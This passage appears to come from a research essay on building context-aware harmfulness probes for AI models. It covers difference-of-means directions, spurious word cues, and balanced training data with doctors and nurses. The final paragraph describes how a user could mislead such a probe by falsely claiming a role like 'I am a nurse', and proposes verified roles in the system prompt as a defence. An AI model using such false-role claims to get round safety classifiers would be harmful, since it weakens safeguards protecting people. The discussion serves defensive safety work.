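Training on all four cases in equal numbers solves the problem. The topic and the recipient average out within each class, so the difference of means is (0, 0, 2). This direction isolates the combination, however strongly the model represents the topic. A few examples with doctors may not be enough. If doctors make up a tenth of each class, the difference of means is (4.8, 0, 2), and this direction still ranks the doctor's requests in the wrong order. A logistic probe could do better on the same data, because it can classify every example correctly only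 by giving enough weight to the combination.

If "nurse" appears only in harmless examples, a probe can learn to lower its score for any request containing the word, much as other probes raised their scores for "kill" in XSTest's safe prompts. The training data therefore need requests that a nurse's role makes appropriate, requests whose harmfulness it doesn't change, and requests that it makes worse, such as one for help in hiding a medication error from a patient. These data would also give a word-only classifier few useful cues, making the probe's success easier to interpret.

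A probe that takes context into account is easier to mislead. Anyone can type "I am a nurse", and the probe will respond the same way whether or not this is true if the rest of the text is identical. Das and Fioretto assume that the assistant knows the user's role or can infer it. A developer could make information about the role more reliable by taking it from a login and putting it in the system prompt, where users can't edit it. The probe would then have to distinguish a role stated there from one the user claims, and its training data would need examples in which the two conflict.
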